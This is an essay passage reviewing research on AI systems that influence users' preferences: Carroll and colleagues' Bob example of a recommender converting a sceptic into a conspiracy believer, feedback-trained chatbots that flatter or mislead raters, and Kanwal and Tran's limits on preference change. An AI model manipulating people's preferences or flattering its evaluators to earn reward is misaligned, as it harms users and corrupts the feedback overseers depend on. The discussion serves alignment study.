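When Bob's final preferences count, the system has a strong incentive to convert him, and one day is enough to do it. He objects beforehand but is pleased afterwards, when he is asked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers resembles optimising for final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They say this resemblance depends on a simplified account of how such training works.

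Each day could instead be counted by Bob's preferences on that day, which sounds fairer because he is the one living through it. The system then loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, so converting him breaks even over two days and produces a gain over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time, since users click according to what they want at that moment.

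Of the four targets, only the reflective one protects Bob in both columns, and only because we assumed what he would conclude. If we had assumed +100 instead of −100, the system would turn Bob from a sceptic into a believer, and this would count as helping him. With −100, if Bob is already a believer, the system refuses him the videos he asks for every day, perhaps for the rest of his life. Bob's viewing history doesn't determine what counts as proper reflection, so someone has to decide.

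We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is bad. The same numbers could describe Viktor, who hates his first music lessons but comes to love playing. Most people would be glad that somebody had persuaded him to persist. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that their example has versions with the same mathematical structure in which the influence seems desirable.

### The constant that converts Bob

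The daily figures hide an assumption that Broome's rule would not allow. They treat 100 to Bob the sceptic as the same amount as 100 to Bob the believer. Suppose that being a believer also makes him anxious, and that this costs him 60 a day whatever he watches. The third row for the sceptic now comes to

−100 + (100 − 60) + (100 − 60) = −20,

so over three days the system leaves him alone. The cost of anxiety is a case of g(χ). It has no effect on what Bob clicks on, but it decides whether the system turns him into a believer.

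Carroll and colleagues prove that the danger increases with the planning horizon in some cases, so building systems that look only a short way ahead can sometimes help. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first once he has left it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing him than it ever could without doing so, a system that maximises day-by-day reward will change him if it plans far enough ahead. But planning less far ahead can also do harm. In another of their examples, clickbait brings more reward today but makes users distrust the site later, so a system that considered only today would choose it, while one that planned further ahead would not.

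They also propose a much more cautious rule, under which the system may follow a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his sceptical self rejects the videos. It would also stop the system from encouraging Viktor, because he hates the first lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule permits only inaction. They found that none of the eight targets avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution.

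They offer proofs and small invented examples, but no data about real users. An example like Bob's is enough to show that a target can go wrong, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. In practice the system would have to learn both, though they argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since designers would still have to choose a target even if the system had perfect knowledge.

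The model cannot directly represent a preference about one's own preferences, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another. Bob can object to the videos, but not separately to becoming someone who likes them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such preferences would help identify which influence is legitimate. An observer would still have to discover those preferences, and the smokers' savings accounts show how indirect the evidence can be.

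### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, concludes that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. Some changes of preference are easy to handle. If Bob believes the videos only because he hasn't seen the evidence against them, a system could aim at what he would want if he had. The same approach works for someone who is still discovering what she likes. But Anne may come to prefer settling down without having learned anything, in which case neither of her preferences is better informed. People can also come to want less because they have adapted to oppression. The paper argues that in such cases, a system can't determine which preferences to serve by using better information or a weighted sum of the preferences of past and future selves.

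The proposed alternative is to train general-purpose systems to meet the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options instead of picking one. It leaves room for her values to change through reflection or experience, and it doesn't manipulate them. If Hugo asked such an assistant about the music course, it would tell him what graduates of the course report and help him think about whether he wants to be musical. It would not need to quantify how much he would value being musical.

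This seems a sensible way to treat Hugo, who can make up his own mind. It is less helpful when the assistant cannot avoid influencing someone. Viktor asks each week whether he should give up his lessons, and how encouraging the assistant sounds may determine what he comes to love. To answer him well, the assistant needs to know which ways of changing a person are acceptable, and the standard of a good assistant assumes it already does. The paper leaves such standards for society to agree on. It describes itself as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and does not test whether an assistant trained in this way would treat its users better.

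### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to say more about which changes are acceptable. In their view, people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. These layers can conflict, they change over time, and people form them partly by dealing with the world, including AI systems. Kanwal and Tran therefore think designers should limit how a system affects the development of its user's preferences. Within those limits, the system maximises an estimate of how well the person's life goes.

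They propose five limits:

- The system must not create too much conflict between the layers.
- At the end of the period, the person must not regret too much of what happened.
- The system may change her preferences only so far and so fast.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit compares her expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline. If d(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then

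d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B limits the total change and δ limits the change at any one time. To apply this to Bob, we could write 0 for a sceptic and 1 for a believer. The videos move him from 0 to 1 in a day, so any δ below 1 rules them out.

For Viktor, the result depends on the baseline. If we compare his progress with what would have happened without help, learning to love music is a large change and the limit may forbid it. If we compare it with what a good human teacher would have achieved, there may be no difference. Kanwal and Tran mention a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline works badly for someone who is already addicted, since the limit would then protect the addiction.

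Unlike the reward figures, these limits can distinguish Viktor from Bob. Both are content at the end, so both changes pass the test of regret. But if the conspiracy theories are false, the videos make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while piano lessons don't do this to Viktor's. Checking accuracy would not help if a system made someone care about little except collecting watches, without telling him anything untrue. He might not regret the change either, so designers would have to rely on the limits on conflict and on the amount of change.

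No experiment has tested this proposal yet. Kanwal and Tran do cite evidence that systems influence people. In one experiment, with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported higher well-being. These results give a reason to want limits, but they don't show that these five would work. Kanwal and Tran describe their formal model as a sketch, and leave as open research questions how to measure the layers, the conflict between them and the distance d, and how large B and δ should be.

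The system would still have to use the person's behaviour, feedback and language to estimate how well a life goes. If it can help someone to become musical, that estimate has to include how much being musical is worth to him in itself. The limits restrict how far a system can act on a wrong estimate, but they don't improve the estimate.
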